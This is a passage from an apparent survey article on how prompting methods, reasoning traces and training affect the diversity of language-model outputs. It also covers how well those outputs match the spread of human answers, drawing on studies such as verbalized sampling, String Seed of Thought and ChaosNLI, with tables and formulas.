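The average cosine similarity between ideas was 0.377 with the basic prompt and 0.255 with the staged one, compared with 0.243 for ideas from a class of business students. Other tactics made little difference. Similarity was 0.368 with a prompt that cast GPT-4 as Steve Jobs and 0.374 with one that offered it a $200 tip.

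The two main figures come from different versions of GPT-4, however, because the version used for the basic prompt could not handle the staged prompt. Meincke and colleagues also excluded the staged runs in which the model left its first list unchanged, about 15% of the total. The students' pool combined many people's ideas, while each GPT-4 pool came from one session.

A second comparison used the newer version for both prompts and generated about 1,200 ideas per session. The researchers estimated how many ideas each prompt could produce in total, much as ecologists estimate a fish population from how often they catch the same fish twice. If a prompt can produce $T$ equally likely ideas, then $N$ attempts should give about

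$$U=T\,(1-e^{-N/T})$$

different ones. With the basic prompt, 13.8% of the ideas were repeats, which implies a total of about 3,700. With the staged prompt, 11.7% were repeats, which implies about 4,700. The estimate is sensitive, since a difference of two percentage points in repeats becomes a difference of 27% in the total. The advantage also faded within a session, and after about 750 ideas it was negligible.

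These figures concern variety within a session. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, also measured variety between sessions. They collected ten ideas for fitness products in each of 99 sessions and sorted the ideas by health goal, psychological need and type of product, using a total of 28 categories. For variety within a session, they measured how many new categories each further idea added, with a maximum of three. For variety between sessions, they counted how many categories the first ideas from ten sessions covered together. Ten ideas of exactly the same kind would cover three categories. The table shows how a staged prompt changed both measures.

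| Model | New categories per idea, within a session | Categories covered by ten first ideas |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.02 → 1.35 | 8.71 → 9.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.99 → 1.41 | 4.22 → 8.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.90 → 1.20 | 9.14 → 7.11 |
| People, without stages | 1.02 | 14.29 |

The staged prompt made the ideas within each session more varied on all three models, but it made the first ideas of different sessions less varied on Gemini. Even where the first ideas became more varied, they covered far fewer categories than people's did. Giving each session a different persona, such as a retired politician or a hobbyist radio DJ, varied the first ideas more and raised the number of categories to between 13 and 14 on every model. Unlike the staged prompt, the persona prompt changes from session to session.

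It is doubtful that written reasoning caused the gains on GPT-4o. The staged prompt told the model to return only the ten finished ideas. GPT-4o has no separate reasoning trace, so if it followed this instruction, it never wrote down the titles or the revisions. The staged prompt also asked for all ten ideas at once, while the ordinary prompt asked for one at a time. In a follow-up, Deng and colleagues had GPT-4o revise ten ideas it had already written one by one. Across 83 sessions, the number of different category combinations rose from 85 to 103, compared with 152 when the model wrote all ten ideas together. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from having the model write short ideas together and telling it to make them differ.

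### Verbalized sampling

A list can also help somebody who wants only one response. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) ask the model for several responses, such as five jokes about coffee, and a probability for each. The model might assign 0.35 to the first joke and 0.25 to the second. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version that ends by drawing one joke at random according to those probabilities.

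The method is meant to counter what Zhang and colleagues call typicality bias. People who compare responses for preference training tend to favor familiar text, so the training teaches models to produce it. A model trained this way keeps giving the most typical joke when asked for one, but it can include others when asked for five.

Drawing at random from the list can vary the answers even if every run produces the same list. Suppose the list always gives the river a probability of 0.6, the thief 0.3 and the weaver 0.1. If software draws from it for each user, the answers have an entropy of 1.30 bits, and all of the randomness comes from the software. The method only helps if the stated probabilities are more even than the model's answers when it is asked directly. If those answers are always "river", the list must give the river a probability below 100%.

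In creative writing, Zhang and colleagues found that verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as direct prompting, without reducing factual accuracy or safety. Direct prompting asks for only one response, so some of the gain may come from asking for more than one.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request to list all the answers to a question. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers to simple questions, it covered 93% of the possible answers with the plain request and 78% with the original verbalized sampling prompt. A small Llama model covered 92% and 89%. Some of the gap comes from the wording and placement of the prompts. Adding probabilities to the plain request lowered GPT-4o's coverage only to 87% and raised Llama's to 94%. On this evidence, stating probabilities does little to help a model list more of the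 possible answers. It could still affect which answer is finally drawn from the list, which this comparison did not test.

### Thinking in another language

Changing the language of the reasoning trace can also make outputs more varied. Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, asked models questions in English, had them think in another language and collected answers in English. They started the trace with "Okay, the user is asking", translated into the chosen language, and the model usually continued in that language. At the end of the trace, they inserted an English sentence announcing an answer in English.

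They collected 15 answers to each of 100 open-ended questions from a test called NoveltyBench, at a temperature of 0.6. In single-language sampling, the model thought in the same language all 15 times. In mixed-language sampling, it used a different language each time. A separate model grouped functionally equivalent answers, and the score was the number of groups divided by 15. The table converts the scores into the average number of different answers out of 15.

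| Model | English | Average of 14 other languages | Best single language | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.3 | 5.4 | 6.2 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.9 | 4.7 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.3 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-14B | 5.7 | 6.9 | 7.9 | 7.8 |

Thinking in English gave the least varied answers on all three Qwen3 models, and thinking in Hebrew gave the most varied. On DeepSeek-14B, only Malay gave less varied answers than English. Xu and Zhang also compared the models' internal activity while they were thinking in different languages. The further a language's activity was from that of English, the more varied the answers tended to be, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.88.

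The gains were much smaller when measured with embeddings. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average similarity between answers fell by only 1 to 2.6 points when the models switched from English to other languages. Average quality, as graded by GPT-4o mini, fell by 1 to 2.2 points. Xu and Zhang found no clear tendency for the most varied languages to give the worst answers, but DeepSeek-14B shows signs of one. Its most varied language, Tagalog, scored 90.7 for quality, against 95.8 for English, so some of that variety may come from weaker answers.

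Mixed-language sampling should give more varied answers than the average single language. The entropy identity used earlier for traces and answers also holds for languages and answers, so mixing languages can never give less entropy than the average language does alone. Beating the *best* single language is a stronger result, which mixed-language sampling achieved in five of eight comparisons across two sets of questions. It also ran out of new answers more slowly when Xu and Zhang raised the number of samples to 200 and used about 100 languages.

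On multiple-choice questions about values, mixing the languages used for reasoning raised the entropy of Qwen3-8B's answers from 40 to 59 on a scale from 0 to 100. Higher entropy does not mean that the answers match those of any real population. The study did not include answers given without reasoning, so it shows that the language of a trace affects variety, but not whether reasoning itself increases it.

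### Random choice

Coin flips are a harder test because the correct distribution is known exactly. A model asked repeatedly to flip a fair coin should answer heads about half the time, so one that reasons its way to the same answer every time has failed. Qwen3 chose the number 42 less often in thinking mode, but it was still not a reliable source of random numbers.

Reasoning about a random choice easily turns into an argument for one option. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) prints logs in which Llama-3.1 had to output 1 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise, and explain its steps. Its explanations include a plan to flip a coin three times, although the model has no coin, and a "fair and transparent decision" to choose from a particular interval.

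Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, tested five models on random choices, three of them trained to reason. They compared the intended probabilities $P$ with the observed shares $Q$ using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With $M_i=(P_i+Q_i)/2$, this is

$$\mathrm{JS}=\frac12\sum_i P_i\ln\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\frac12\sum_i Q_i\ln\frac{Q_i}{M_i}$$

A perfect match scores 0. The table shows the scores multiplied by 1,000, first for an ordinary request and then for the method the paper is named after.

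| Model | Trained to reason | Equal odds | Unequal odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | no | 6.0 → 2.9 | 111.5 → 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | no | 15.6 → 4.4 | 117.3 → 9.6 |
| o4-mini | yes | 3.3 → 0.9 | 86.1 → 13.1 |
| QwQ-32B | yes | 2.4 → 3.4 | 109.5 → 2.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 36.1 → 3.0 | 69.6 → 1.5 |

With an ordinary request, the reasoning models were not consistently better. When the odds were equal, two of them came closest to an even split, but DeepSeek-R1 was the furthest away, with a score equivalent to a split of about 76 to 24. DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model, scored the equivalent of 61 to 39. When the odds were unequal, all five models did badly. GPT-4o scored 117.3 in every run, exactly what a model gets by always giving the more likely answer when that answer should come up 70% of the time. The reasoning models did somewhat better, but they also differ from the other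 two in their training.

Every model became much better at choosing with unequal odds when the prompt told it *how* to be random, by first writing a random string of characters and then calculating its choice from the string. One method that models came up with is to add up the characters' numerical codes, divide the sum by a number and use the remainder. For example, to give heads a 70% chance, a model can divide by 10 and let remainders from 0 to 6 mean heads and those from 7 to 9 mean tails. This gives the right odds as long as all ten remainders are equally likely. The codes for the string "k7Qz" are 107, 55, 81 and 122, which add up to 365, so the remainder is 5 and the answer is heads.

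The characters don't have to be perfectly random. Suppose a model favors characters with odd codes and picks them 70% of the time, independently of one another. The chance that the sum of $n$ codes is odd then differs from one half by

$$\tfrac12\,(0.4)^n$$

which is 20 percentage points for one character but only half a point for five. Misaki and Akiba prove a similar bound for more than two options. They also prove that a more elaborate calculation works when each character depends on the earlier ones, provided that no character is ever too predictable. The method would fail if the model wrote the same string every time.

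Here the random choice happens entirely in the trace. Once the model has written the string, arithmetic determines the answer, so the single-trace spread is zero and all the variety is between traces. Verbalized sampling with a fixed list is the opposite case, because the answer isn't decided until the final draw.

Misaki and Akiba used a similar prompt for open-ended requests, asking the model to use the string to produce "one diverse response". On NoveltyBench, this gave more varied responses than rewording the prompt or raising the temperature, with no loss of quality.

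### Rare words in a million poems

These prompts can only bring out variety that the model is able to produce. In *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (October 2026), Matthews and Hamilton looked for variety that models can produce but don't, using about 1.1 million poems by 16 open-weight models. The poems covered 15 forms, such as haiku and sonnets, and 248 subjects. To avoid depending on one wording, the researchers also had models write the requests, which gave 70,680 different prompts.

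The poems were highly repetitive. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and Ministral models began 16.8% of theirs with "in twilight's hush". The most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up 31% to 50% of all rhymes, depending on the model, compared with 12% in a much smaller collection of published human poems. Yet every model rhymed at least 3,794 different words.

Matthews and Hamilton therefore object to treating "mode collapse", the usual name for this kind of sameness, as a catastrophic failure. They argue that the models have learned to write varied poems but avoid doing so, which they prefer to call "model laziness". They say the rarer words and rhymes are still available, and that users should ask for something specific and unusual.

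The objection depends on what "mode collapse" means. *PRISM* (2026) defines it as a concentration of outputs on "a small set of familiar semantic modes", and a concentrated distribution can still have a long tail of rare outputs. The two papers that Matthews and Hamilton cite for the catastrophic view are about *model* collapse, in which models deteriorate because they train on text that other models generated. "Laziness" is also a flawed term because it suggests a choice, while the study measured only that some words are much less frequent than others.

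The poems may also overstate how much variety is easy to get from a model. Each model wrote roughly one poem per prompt, so many of the rare words could come from the range of subjects. A poem about incarceration needs different words from one about gardening. Someone who sends the same request a thousand times might get far fewer rare words, and the study did not test whether thinking would produce more of them.

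## Minority answers and human disagreement

When people disagree on a question, researchers have to survey many of them to learn how often each answer should come up, whereas the right proportions for a fair coin flip are known in advance. They can then check whether a model gives each answer about as often as people do. If 20% of people choose an answer, a model keeps that minority answer by choosing it about 20% of the time. A model that chose it 50% of the time would give more varied answers but match people less well.

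### Measuring the match

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, built the ChaosNLI dataset by collecting 100 judgments on each of 4,645 items. Most items come from two older datasets, MNLI and SNLI. For these, annotators read a short context and a statement, then labeled the statement as definitely correct ("entailment"), definitely incorrect ("contradiction") or neither ("neutral"). For the rest, which come from αNLI, annotators chose the more likely of two explanations.

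For MNLI and SNLI, Nie and colleagues chose items on which only three of five earlier annotators had agreed. They mixed in items that nearly everyone answers the same way and blocked annotators who got too many of them wrong, so carelessness probably explains little of the disagreement. When 100 people judged each item, the most common label changed on 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items, so five people are evidently too few to show how people's answers are divided.

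One context describes a woman sitting on a bench with headphones on, and the statement is that she is listening to music. Of 100 annotators, 93 chose neutral and 7 chose entailment. Another context describes a person gliding at sunrise under a huge parachute, and the statement is that the person is falling to safety. Annotators split 50-50 between entailment and neutral.

Researchers usually measure the match with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, as in the coin-flip experiments, but with the share of people who gave each answer in place of the intended probabilities. Suppose someone flips a fair coin to pick either a random person or the model, and reveals only the answer. The divergence is the mutual information between the answer and its source, which is the average amount of information the answer gives about whether it came from the person or the model. It is 0 when the two distributions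 are identical and ln 2, or about 0.69, when they have no answer in common. Many papers report its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance.

The table applies the measure to three invented models. Shares are in the order entailment, neutral, contradiction.

| Model's answers | Entropy (bits) | Divergence, headphones (7/93/0) | Divergence, parachute (50/50/0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0/100/0 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.216 |
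| 33/33/33 | 1.58 | 0.236 | 0.132 |
| 93/7/0 | 0.37 | 0.440 | 0.124 |

The model that always answers "neutral" has no variety, but on the headphones item its answers are much closer to people's than those of the model that picks evenly. On the parachute item, the model that picks evenly is closer. On the headphones item, the answers of the model in the last row have exactly the same entropy as people's, but they are the furthest from people's because the model often gives the rare answer and seldom gives the common one.

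No model should be expected to score exactly 0. When Nie and colleagues gave 200 items from each part to a new group of annotators, again with 100 judgments per item, the average distance between the two groups' answers was still 0.04 to 0.07.

### Sampled answers and stated percentages

A researcher can ask a model the same question many times and count the answers, or ask it once what percentage of people would give each answer. A model may do well on one of these tests and badly on the other. For example, a model that always answers "heads" when asked to flip a coin can still correctly state that the chance of heads is 50%.

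In *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues compared the two methods on 59 economic questions from a 2019 Pew Research Center survey. They tested three base models and a post-trained version of each. To sample answers, they had the model reply in its own words as an interviewee from either the general public or one of six groups, such as Republicans or Protestants. Another model then sorted the replies into the survey's four options. They got the stated percentages by asking the model for them.

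The table shows the total variation distance from the real survey results, meaning the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. A distribution with four equally likely answers would score 0.271.

| Model | Sampled, base | Sampled, post-trained | Stated, base | Stated, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
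| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Sampled answers from the post-trained models were much further from public opinion than random picks would have been, even though the researchers raised the temperature to 1.5 to encourage variety. The base models did little better than random on this measure, but clearly better on one that gives credit for choosing a neighboring option. The two larger post-trained models were better than their base models at stating percentages. Post-training had apparently preserved their information about minority opinions but made them less likely to give minority answers.

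Post-trained models also made the differences between groups about twice as large as in the survey, while base models shrank them to about 70% of their size in the survey. A post-trained model playing a Republican may therefore give the stereotypical Republican answer nearly every time. Grief-Albert and colleagues did not compare answers with and without reasoning, so their results concern the effect of training.

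### Predicting when annotators disagree

Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, did make that comparison, mainly using percentages stated by the models. They used five datasets in which several people had labeled each item: one on hate speech, three on whether a post expresses positive, negative or ambiguous emotion, and one on which of two chatbot replies is more helpful. They tested 60 setups, combining three kinds of reasoning (none, step-by-step prompting, and models trained to reason), five model sizes from 8 to 671 billion weights, prompts with and without five labeled examples, and stated or sampled answers.

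All the labels have two options, so a single share $p_d$ describes how people split on item $d$, and the variance of their labels is $p_d(1-p_d)$. It is 0 when everyone agrees and 0.25 when people split evenly. Variance correlation is the ordinary correlation, across all items, between this variance and the one implied by the model's share $\hat p_d$:

$$\mathrm{VarCorr}=\mathrm{Corr}\bigl(p_d(1-p_d),\ \hat p_d(1-\hat p_d)\bigr)$$

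A high value means the model can predict which items people will disagree about, but its percentages can still be wrong. If 20% of people call a post hateful and the model estimates 80%, the two variances are identical. Ni and colleagues therefore also measured the average error, $|p_d-\hat p_d|$.

Stated percentages had a lower average error than sampled answers in 98% of comparisons on contested items. However, the sampling prompt asked ten times for the *most likely* human label. If 60% of people call a post hateful, a perfect model should answer "hateful" all ten times, which would look like a prediction that everyone agrees. Correct answers to this prompt therefore can't reproduce a split among people, unlike the samples of Grief-Albert and colleagues, where each reply stood for one person.

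When models stated percentages, those trained to reason did better than their ordinary counterparts in only 18% of 50 matched comparisons on contested items, but step-by-step prompting improved the ordinary models in 70% of comparisons. Only the step-by-step comparison keeps the weights the same, so the reasoning models' low win rate may come from their training.

It also matters whether the ordinary models were reasoning. The table shows the average error on contested items, in percentage points, for prompts without examples. Each figure averages five model sizes.

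| Dataset | Ordinary, direct answer | Ordinary, step by step | Trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 27.2 | 20.2 | 24.0 |
| Hate speech | 23.3 | 20.7 | 22.2 |
| Positive emotion | 29.4 | 23.7 | 26.0 |
| Negative emotion | 27.9 | 21.7 | 26.1 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 22.3 | 19.3 | 24.6 |

On all five datasets, the models trained to reason did worse than ordinary models that reasoned step by step. They did better than ordinary models that answered directly on four of the five, but worse on four of the five when the prompt included labeled examples. The low win rate is therefore poor evidence that reasoning models are worse at this than models that answer directly.

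The contested items also favor cautious predictions. Ni and colleagues selected items on which the minority made up between a third and a half of annotators, so a model that answered "50%" every time would never be off by more than 16.7 points. Every average error in the table is larger than that. Suppose one model predicts that 95% of annotators will call a post hateful, and another predicts 75%. If everyone calls it hateful, the first model is off by 5 points and the second by 25. If only 60% do, the errors are 35 and 15.

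The other results fit the idea that models trained to reason are bolder. On randomly chosen items, where people agree more often, the reasoning models had a lower average error than the ordinary models in 62% of comparisons. The two groups did not differ significantly in variance correlation, so there is no clear sign that the reasoning models were worse at predicting which items people would disagree on.

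Ni and colleagues suggest that training on problems with a single right answer makes models less able to handle questions with several debatable answers. They read 40 examples on which DeepSeek-R1 and its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, gave different predictions. In 85% of them, R1's response focused on the annotation guidelines and treated them as if everyone would apply them in the same way, while V3's response took account of differences in people's backgrounds.

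But only the largest of the five reasoning models, R1 itself, was trained with checkable rewards. The other four are smaller models that learned to imitate R1's outputs. Karouzos and colleagues found that most of the Olmo 3 Think model's loss of diversity happened during this kind of imitation, so the deficit may come more from copying a single teacher than from the rewards. Larger reasoning models also tended to do better on contested items in four of the five datasets, so the results don't suggest that R1 did worst.

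### Swapping reasoning traces between models

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, kept the weights fixed and changed the reasoning trace. They ran seven open reasoning models on ChaosNLI and recorded each model's scores for the answer letters before and after its trace. They then inserted each model's traces into all seven models, which gave 49 combinations.

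The next table shows four of these combinations for MNLI. R1-Llama is a Llama model trained on R1's outputs. Accuracy is the share of items where the model's top answer matched the most common human answer.

| Model reading the trace | Accuracy, Qwen3's traces | Accuracy, R1-Llama's traces | Divergence, Qwen3's traces | Divergence, R1-Llama's traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 64.4% | 69.1% | 0.080 | 0.084 |
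| R1-Llama | 64.4% | 68.9% | 0.075 | 0.077 |

Accuracy depends almost entirely on who wrote the trace, while divergence from people depends more on who reads it. Chen and colleagues measured this with an analysis of variance, which treats each result as a sum:

$$y_{ij}=\mu+\alpha_i+\beta_j+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_i$ is the effect of the model reading the trace, $\beta_j$ is the effect of the trace's source, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the residual. The analysis divides the variance in the results among these effects. In the four combinations above, the trace's source accounts for 99.9% of the variance in accuracy but only 20% of the variance in divergence. Across all 49 combinations on MNLI, the source accounts for 99.5% of the variance in accuracy and 8.7% of the variance in divergence, while the model reading the trace accounts for 83.3% of the variance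 in divergence. The source's share of the variance in divergence is larger on the other two parts of ChaosNLI, at 22.2% for SNLI and 15.2% for αNLI.

The later part of the trace had the most influence on the top answer. When the researchers cut the MNLI traces off halfway, the source of the trace explained 4.3% of the variance in accuracy, compared with 65.2% when they cut them off nine tenths of the way through. Chen and colleagues attribute the increase to traces usually ending with a firm verdict, such as a statement that A must be the correct choice. Welch and colleagues found a similar effect with image questions, where confidence rose because the trace had already stated the answer.

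Chen and colleagues conclude that a reasoning trace determines which answer ranks first, while the model's own tendencies determine how the remaining probability is divided. The evidence for the first claim is strong, but the second is less certain because the analysis averages over roughly 1,500 items in each part of ChaosNLI. A different trace could bring a model closer to people on half of the items and move it further away on the other half without changing the average. The trace could therefore explain only a small share of the variance in average divergence and still have large effects on individual items.

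### Why reasoning seemed to improve the match

After reasoning, all seven models diverged less from people on αNLI, and all but ByteDance's Seed model did so on MNLI and SNLI. This is surprising at first, because a reasoning trace that ends in a firm verdict should leave little probability for minority answers.

The explanation is probably how Chen and colleagues turned scores into probabilities. Models normally use softmax, the exponential formula given at the start, but Chen and colleagues divided each score by the sum of the scores for all the options. Because the scores were typically above 10, this produces very even shares. Scores of 20, 18 and 15 become 38%, 34% and 28%, whereas softmax at temperature 1 gives 88%, 12% and 1%.

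The published figures suggest that the measured distributions did start out nearly even. Nie and colleagues report that equal shares for every label are at an average distance of 0.302 from people on MNLI, 0.383 on SNLI and 0.321 on αNLI. The squares of these numbers are about 0.09, 0.15 and 0.10. Before reasoning, the models of Chen and colleagues scored 0.077 to 0.095, 0.124 to 0.145 and 0.094 to 0.112. (They define their measure with the square root, but the figures only make sense without it.)

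A model that starts from an even split can get closer to human judgments by becoming a little more certain, even if it favors the wrong answer. On one MNLI item, 56 annotators chose contradiction, 44 chose neutral and nobody chose entailment. An even three-way split has a divergence of 0.134 from these judgments. If reasoning moves the model to 35% contradiction, 40% neutral and 25% entailment, the divergence falls to 0.099, although the top answer, neutral, is now wrong. This could explain why Qwen3's accuracy on MNLI fell from 68.8% to 64.4% while its divergence fell from 0.093 to 0.080.

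An invented example shows how much the method of converting a model's scores affects the result. Suppose people split 70/25/5 on a question, and reasoning changes the model's scores for the three answers from 20, 18 and 15 to 24, 18 and 14. The table shows these scores converted in four ways.

| Conversion | Shares before | Shares after | Divergence from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each score divided by the sum | 38/34/28 | 43/32/25 | 0.073 → 0.055 |
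| Softmax, temperature 10 | 41/34/25 | 52/29/19 | 0.059 → 0.029 |
| Softmax, temperature 1 | 88/12/1 | 99.8/0.2/0 | 0.027 → 0.111 |
| Softmax, temperature 0.1 | 100/0/0 | 100/0/0 | 0.117 → 0.117 |

Reasoning seems to bring the model's answers closer to people's with either of the first two conversions. But at temperature 1, a common setting for sampling answers, the same change nearly eliminates the minority answers. Chen and colleagues got similar results when they repeated their MNLI variance analysis with softmax, but they used a temperature of 10, which also makes the shares more even.

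Dividing by the sum also makes the shares depend on the overall level of the scores. Adding 20 to every score leaves softmax unchanged, so the model would give each answer exactly as often as before, but dividing by the sum would flatten the shares further, from 38/34/28 to 35/34/31. If one model's scores generally run higher than another's, that alone would produce a difference in divergence, which the variance analysis would attribute to the model reading the trace. The check with softmax removes this problem. In that check, that model's share of the variance on MNLI fell only from 83.3% to 77.1%, so different score levels can't account for most of it.

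The two studies of disagreement therefore conflict less than they seem to. In both, adding a reasoning trace without changing the weights usually improved the measured match with people. Ni and colleagues' unfavorable result comes from comparing models with different weights. Their finding about step-by-step prompting is the more solid of the two favorable findings, because a stated percentage needs no conversion.

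Neither study shows how often a user would see a minority answer. Chen and colleagues measured spread only within single traces, using one trace per item from each source, and Ni and colleagues' samples were all guesses at the majority label. A reasoning model could be certain at the end of each trace and still split 70/25/5 across traces, as people do. To find out, researchers would need to sample many new traces for each ChaosNLI item, with thinking on and off at the same temperature, and compare the counts with the 100 human judgments.

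### National opinion

*Demographic Pluralism* (2026), by Wu, Chen and colleagues, found that step-by-step reasoning moved models' answers further from people's. The task was to predict how people in 131 countries had answered survey questions on politics and values, with 28,763 combinations of country and question. One baseline asked the model to answer directly, as somebody from the country. Another first asked for a step-by-step analysis and told the model to consider the views of different demographic groups.

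The baseline's answers were further from real opinion with reasoning than without it in seven of eight comparisons. These covered four models, each tested on the full set of questions and on a smaller set about health and the environment. On the full set, the average Jensen–Shannon distance rose from 0.322 to 0.391 for Mistral-7B and from 0.418 to 0.481 for Phi-3.5. In the one exception, the distance for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.391 to 0.389.

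The contrast with Chen and colleagues may again be due to measurement. Wu and colleagues measured the answer probabilities after a single trace and at a temperature of 0.1, which exaggerates any preference. At that setting, a slight preference of 60% to 40% appears as 98% to 2%. Mistral-7B also wrote all the traces, so the other three models were given the reasoning of a small model from 2023. Only Mistral's results show what happened when a model used its own reasoning, and those results got worse on both sets of questions.

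Wu and colleagues' proposed method also has a model write text before it answers, but repeats this many times. For each question and country, it creates fictional people from different demographic groups and writes one to three short opinions for each person, or about 88 opinions on average. The model then answers once per opinion, and the method averages the resulting distributions. This reduced Phi-3.5's distance to 0.267.

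Averaging helps because confident answers can together form a spread-out distribution, just as decisive traces can split between the river and the thief. When the researchers allowed only one opinion per demographic group, Qwen2.5-7B's distance rose from 0.211 to 0.314 on the questions they could check against individual survey records. But much of this variety comes from the prompts, which each assign a different person. Repeating one ordinary prompt with new traces might produce far less variety.

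### Simulated survey respondents

Market researchers use models for a related task, predicting how particular people would answer new questions. *Synthetic Personalities* tested this on 500 participants in a long-running German household survey. The models received up to 766 of a person's earlier answers, as a summary or a dialogue, and predicted that person's answers to 183 other questions.

The main measure of spread was the variance ratio, which despite its name compares standard deviations. For each question with ordered or numerical answers, it divides the standard deviation of the simulated answers by that of the real ones:

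$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{simulated}}}{\sigma_{\text{human}}}$$

A ratio below 1 means the simulated people are too alike. Suppose five people rate their satisfaction 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a model predicts 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4. The predictions are close, but the ratio is 0.63 because the model predicted less extreme ratings for the most and least satisfied people.

Thinking raised the average ratio of Gemma 4's standard deviation to the human one from 0.83 to 0.93, or from roughly 69% to 86% of the human variance. Accuracy changed by no more than two percentage points. The correlation between simulated and real answers across participants rose by 0.036, so at least some of the extra spread seems to reflect real differences between people. Random errors would have widened the spread without raising the correlation.

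Gemma 4 is the most informative of the three models because the researchers used the same weights with and without thinking, changing only the prompt. For Qwen 3 and Ministral 3, they switched to separately trained reasoning versions. Thinking also improved Qwen 3's correlation by 0.073, but did not improve Ministral 3's.

This spread differs from the one in the ChaosNLI experiments because each simulated person comes with a different prompt, so the ratio shows how strongly the model responds to differences between people. It could be close to 1 even if each simulated person's answer never changed between runs. The ratio can also be close to 1 when the answers are wrong. If half of the real participants choose 2 and half choose 4 on a five-point scale, a model that divides them between 3 and 5 has a ratio of exactly 1, even though no participant chose 3 or 5.

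## Longer reasoning, voting and discussion between models

Developers can give a reasoning model more computation by letting it write a longer trace, by sampling many answers and returning the most common one (voting), or by having several instances of the model (separate runs, each with its own text) read and respond to one another. A longer trace may change the distribution of answers. Voting leaves that distribution unchanged, but users usually see only its most common answer. In a discussion, each instance's answer depends on what the others wrote.

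### Budgets and effort levels

A developer can set a reasoning budget, which is the maximum number of tokens a model may use in its trace, but models often use far fewer. In *ReasonLab*, Preet, Lin and Patel (2026) logged the tokens that four commercial models used on multiple-choice questions. With a budget of 8,192 reasoning tokens, the models used between 590 and 1,611 on average, or 7% to 20% of the budget. Raising the budget from 1,024 tokens to 8,192 added only 342 to 788 tokens per question and improved accuracy by 0.48 to 2.10 percentage points. When the researchers requested no reasoning, GPT-5 still reasoned on 18.2% of questions.

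Preet and colleagues took one answer per question at temperature 0, so their results don't directly measure variety, but they affect how to interpret studies that vary the budget. If variety is the same at a small budget and at one eight times larger, the model may have reasoned for about as long in both cases.

*MemBubble* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured the variety of answers from GPT-6 Sol, a recent commercial model, at effort levels from "none" to "max". This was one experiment in a paper mainly about how a stored memory of a user's preferences narrows a model's suggestions. Each of the 1,000 questions asked for one item from a category, such as a programming language for a particular job. The model answered every question ten times, a second model grouped the answers that would be equally useful to the user, and the researchers calculated the entropy over the groups.

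Diversity tended to fall slightly as reasoning effort rose. Memory reduced it much more clearly. In the main experiment, GPT-6 Sol's answers had an average entropy of 1.46 bits without memory and between 0.67 and 1.02 bits with the five memory systems. Changing the effort level did not alter the pattern among the memory conditions.

Tan and colleagues kept only questions on which five trial answers from a language model had an entropy above 1.4 bits, which excludes any question where the same answer came up three or more times. The answers therefore had plenty of room to become more uniform, so the small decline is fairly good evidence that more effort does little harm to variety on such requests. This may not apply to questions on which direct answers are nearly always the same, like Qwen3's random numbers, because reasoning has room to increase variety there. The experiment also varied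 the effort setting rather than the length of the trace, and a request for a programming language may not prompt much extra reasoning even at "max".

### Forcing a model to continue

Ni and colleagues forced models to reason for longer by replacing the marker that ends the trace with the word "Wait", which makes the model continue. They tested one and two replacements on the four smaller reasoning models from their study of annotator disagreement, again asking the models to state how annotators would split. This gave 40 comparisons for each extension.

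On the items that divided annotators most, the models' estimates were better in 60% of comparisons after one extension of their reasoning and in 57.5% after two, but neither result was statistically significant. Estimates on these items should have improved if more reasoning helped models take minority views into account. On randomly chosen items, one extension reduced the average error in 65% of comparisons, which was significant. Predictions of the majority label were no better overall.

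This null result is about how well models estimate disagreement, not how much their own answers vary. The extra text may also have come too late to matter, because a reasoning trace usually ends with a firm verdict, and a model that has to continue may mostly generate support for it.

### Literal readings of "some" and "or"

*Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect of trace length when it tested how models interpret ordinary words such as "some" and "or". Someone who hears "Some boys play" usually concludes that not all of them do, although the sentence is logically true even if they all play. Likewise, people often take "or" to mean "one or the other but not both". The researchers asked models whether the speaker believed, for example, that not all the boys play. Both the everyday and the literal readings are defensible, so a shift from one to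 the other is not simply a gain or loss in accuracy.

Each model ran with the same weights in three settings: thinking off, thinking with a capped budget, and thinking with a budget large enough to finish. The table shows the change in Qwen3-8B's share of everyday readings, in percentage points, compared with thinking off.

| Thinking budget | "Some" | "Or" |
|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens | +37.2 | +4.0 |
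| 512 tokens | +5.1 | −15.2 |
| 1,024 tokens | −21.8 | −31.3 |
| Model stops by itself | −28.2 | −36.4 |

A little reasoning made Qwen3-8B much more likely to choose the everyday reading of "some", and a lot of reasoning made it much less likely. A study that tested only one budget could have reported either effect, depending on the budget. Budgets often fail to limit how long a model reasons, but these caps did limit it, because a cap of 128 tokens cuts the model off in the middle of its reasoning.

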